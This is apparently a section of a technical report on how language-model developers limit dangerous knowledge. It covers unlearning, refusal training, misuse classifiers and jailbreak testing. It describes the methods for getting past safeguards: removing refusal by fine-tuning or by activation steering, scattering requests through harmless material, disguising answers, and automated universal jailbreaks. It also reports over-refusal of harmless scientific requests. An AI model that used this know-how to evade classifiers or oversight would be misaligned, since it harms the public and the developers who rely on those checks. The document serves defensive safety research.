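On the five tests for a ceiling, noise in the gradients and the methods in this section have different strengths. Four of the tests separate them:

| Method | Guarantee | Selectivity | Main cost | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the gradients | For every record | Suppresses rare facts in all subjects | A large loss of accuracy | Guarantee holds, but new copies can teach the subject |
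| Certified unlearning | For listed records | Depends on the list | Nearly as much computing as retraining | Guarantee holds, but new copies can teach the subject |
| Ordinary unlearning | None | Damages neighbouring subjects | Low | Knowledge returns quickly |
| CIR and RepSelect | None | Good on a few hundred facts | Low | Held up well against small attacks |
| Filtering | Exact for removed documents | Depends on the filter | A training run for each version | Resisted 300 million tokens |
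| Removable modules | None | Similar to filtering | Labels and extra neurons | Similar to filtering on small attacks |

The remaining test, repeated questions, matters less here than for noise in the output, because all of these methods change the weights and add no fresh noise for an attacker to average out. An attacker can still ask many permitted questions and combine the answers. If the knowledge is only suppressed, rephrasing a question or asking it in another language may also retrieve what the first attempt missed.

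Noise in the gradients also limits the influence of documents that nobody has identified as dangerous, so it could be a useful but narrow backup for a filter. Suppose 1,000 documents describe a hazardous method and a filter catches 99.9% of them. Training at ε = 2 would then limit the influence of the one it misses to a factor of 7.4. If the filter catches only 98%, twenty documents remain and the limit on their combined influence rises to e^40, which gives no protection.

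## Refusal training and filters

Most companies that serve a language model to the public train it to decline dangerous requests and run separate classifiers that screen the questions and answers, rather than trying to remove its dangerous knowledge. Anthropic acknowledges that neither safeguard changes what the model knows. Noise makes an answer less accurate for everyone who asks, while these safeguards either let the exact answer through or block it. How selective they are therefore depends on how well they distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

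### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually begin refusal training by fine-tuning the model on dangerous requests, each paired with a suitable refusal. They also include harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything.

The next stage often uses preferences. For each dangerous request, the developer supplies a refusal, y_r, and a harmful answer, y_h, and marks the refusal as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises the average of

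−log s(β · log(p(y_r)/p₀(y_r)) − β · log(p(y_h)/p₀(y_h)))

Here p is the model's probability for a reply, p₀ is that probability before this stage, and s is the same function as in negative preference optimisation. That method keeps only the term of this loss for the unwanted answer. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the refusal and cut that of the harmful answer to a tenth of its earlier value. With β = 1, s is 20/21 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05, so there is little pressure to change the model further.

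Developers may also use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

All of these methods act on what the model writes. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a harmful answer a thousand times less likely by making only its first token a thousand times less likely. The loss doesn't require the model to forget the rest of the answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on improving refusals, cites evidence that safety training of this kind can remain "shallow and brittle".

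### How little of the model carries refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction in the activations of each chat model studied largely controlled whether the model refused. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing this direction made the models refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

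*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and declining a task that the model can't do, and finds a different direction for each. But pushing a model along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The directions seem to have a common core, and their differences mostly affect the style of the refusal.

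A model can also recognise a harmful request without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes earlier experiments that separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Recognition of harm may therefore be more robust than refusal, which could help explain why random noise sometimes weakens refusals before it weakens the model's abilities.

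### The safety gap

If refusal training only stops a model from sharing what it knows, removing the refusals should make the model far more dangerous but no more knowledgeable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) tests this on Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The researchers measured knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. They measured compliance by asking 283 questions about biological weapons and having another language model judge whether each reply helped or refused.

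Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, although the 70-billion-weight version complied much more often. Removing the safeguards, with a little fine-tuning or by suppressing refusal in the activations, raised compliance to as much as 95% and hardly changed the WMDP scores.

The researchers multiplied a model's WMDP accuracy by its compliance rate to estimate its "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is how much this product rises when the safeguards are removed. WMDP accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, so at 95% compliance the product would rise from 0.52 to 0.81. With the safeguards, it stayed below 0.05 for most models, whatever their size. The gap therefore widens as models grow, and testing only the safeguarded versions would not reveal this.

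The product understates the growth because it uses accuracy without correcting for guessing. With that correction, the smallest model's score falls from 55% to 40% and the largest model's from 85% to 80%, so the largest model's score is about twice the smallest's.

Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the model's answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Suppressing refusal directly caused almost no loss. The researchers tested only two families of models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with ordinary safety training. They call the product a proxy because a model that answers background questions well may do worse on a real weapon design. Even so, the result shows that refusal training clearly fails the test of further training.

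### Classifiers around the model

A company that keeps its weights private can add a second safeguard. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The answer classifier reads the text as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. To train the classifiers, the developers write a "constitution", a list of what is harmful and what is permissible, and use it to generate many artificial examples. When a new threat appears, they can revise the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

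*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Attackers could also get past it by scattering a request through harmless-looking material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the question. The system that replaced it therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

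Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap one in front of it. This linear probe multiplies the activations that the main model has already computed by a set of weights, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm. In their worked example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores as

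z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe reads the main model's activations, so it may detect signs of harm that remain there after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

To compare the designs, the company paid people to attack them and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A design had a serious failure if an attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

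| System | Computing, relative to the older design | Serious failures per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the rebuilt older design also added 23% to the computing needed to run the model, the final one adds less than 1%. The improvement in security is less certain than this saving, because failures were so rare. The final system failed once in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's failure rate, that many attempts would have produced one failure or none about 12% of the time by chance.

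In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, no attack got the final system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. But experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most questions in a subject, for the version with two classifiers in sequence. Finding them required substantial effort and automated tools.

### False refusals

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests, compared with 3,800 for the first system. Some of those requests were real attacks, so the number of false refusals is lower. Most of the improvement seems to predate the new techniques, since the rebuilt older design refused only 0.073% of requests.

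Training with noise, by contrast, made VaultGemma worse for every user on every subject.

An average over all traffic can hide a high refusal rate for a small group. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a working virologist or toxicologist. If all the refusals fell on this group, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean the system blocked half of their requests. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

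In some subjects, no threshold will separate harmful requests from harmless ones well. In *AI #173*, thezvi discusses Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and argues that nobody can draw so fine a line between offensive and defensive requests. If the model is to stay good at coding, either the classifiers will let similar requests through or people will find a way around them. The requests themselves are entangled, because a programmer fixing a flaw and an attacker looking for one may type the same words, and a classifier that sees only the words has to treat them alike.

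### Between refusing and answering

A model can give a partial answer instead of refusing outright. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the reply rather than the user's presumed intention. The model first learns to reason about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe replies in proportion to how severe the harm could be, and rewards helpful ones, including those that help indirectly by suggesting a safer alternative. If asked how a nerve agent works, such a model could explain its effect on the body and how doctors treat it, but leave out how to make it.

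OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with its earlier model o3, which was trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests and considerably more helpful, and its mistakes were less severe. The models differed in other ways too, but OpenAI reports the same pattern in controlled experiments. *ALTSTEER* has a similar aim but is more cautious. It doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but adds an explanation and constructive suggestions to the refusal.

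A partial answer like this resembles the coarsening that US statistical agencies now prefer to adding noise. It is less detailed but can still be true. A student can still learn why a nerve agent is dangerous, and a chemist who needs the exact figures at least knows that something is missing.

The drawback of safe-completions is that each partial answer still gives the user some information. An inferential adversary who asks many permitted questions may find them more useful than refusals, because a full refusal would have given the adversary nothing. The formal bound on leakage across answers does not apply to safe-completions, because nobody has limited how much a single one can reveal.

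### How much effort an attack takes

Without a proof, the best evidence about these safeguards is how long skilled people need to defeat them. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. But the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, notes that every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

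*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, attributes the gain to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to the models' greater ability. Protection therefore varies widely between subjects and companies. Jailbreaking one model for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse took about five hours, but that figure is weak evidence of how long it would take in subjects where the developer had invested less.

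Those hours may overstate the protection now. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

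*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold, and an attacker can choose whichever model with the necessary knowledge is cheapest to jailbreak.

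A good result on such a test does not rule out individual failures. A month earlier, Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed Fable 5's restrictions on cyberattacks within days of its release. A bypass that works on some requests is easier to find than a universal one, and Anthropic may also have strengthened the safeguards between that report and the test.

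The disguises attackers use to get past a filter can reduce the model's ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of disguise on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with the first disguise and to 32.3% with the second. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about half of its margin over guessing with the first and 15% with the second. Filters therefore force some attackers to weaken the model they are using, but the loss varies so much between disguises that less damaging ones probably exist.

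### Repeated attempts and open weights

An attacker who keeps trying to get past a filter gets a complete, exact answer as soon as one attempt works, whereas averaging noisy answers only improves an estimate gradually. In tests on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, the best version of the probe missed about 1.4%. If each new attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 50 attempts about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the operator can close an account long before the fiftieth. Attackers are harder to stop if they spread their attempts over many accounts, or if they ask only harmless-looking questions and combine the answers.

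Unlike noise in the weights, a filter also lets the operator loosen the threshold for a vetted laboratory, tighten it after an attack, or switch off a faulty classifier the same day, without retraining the main model. An open refusal also spares honest users the harm that a wrong answer given without warning can cause.

All of this depends on the operator keeping the weights private. With an open-weight model, filters protect only the people who choose to use them.

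### The release pause of November 2026

A filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, because the knowledge stays in the model and a missed request to a more capable model can do more harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

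The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Separately, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment.

The release pause is a crude limit because it withholds all of the new models' abilities from the public, harmless or harmful, until the company trusts its filters to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The company, which has published some of the strongest results for such filters, is also admitting that the pace of filter development can hold back a product.

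A pause at one company does not stop others from reaching the same level of ability. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays about the same, then within a year of a closed model's release, people can probably download a model with similar cyber abilities and remove any filters it has.
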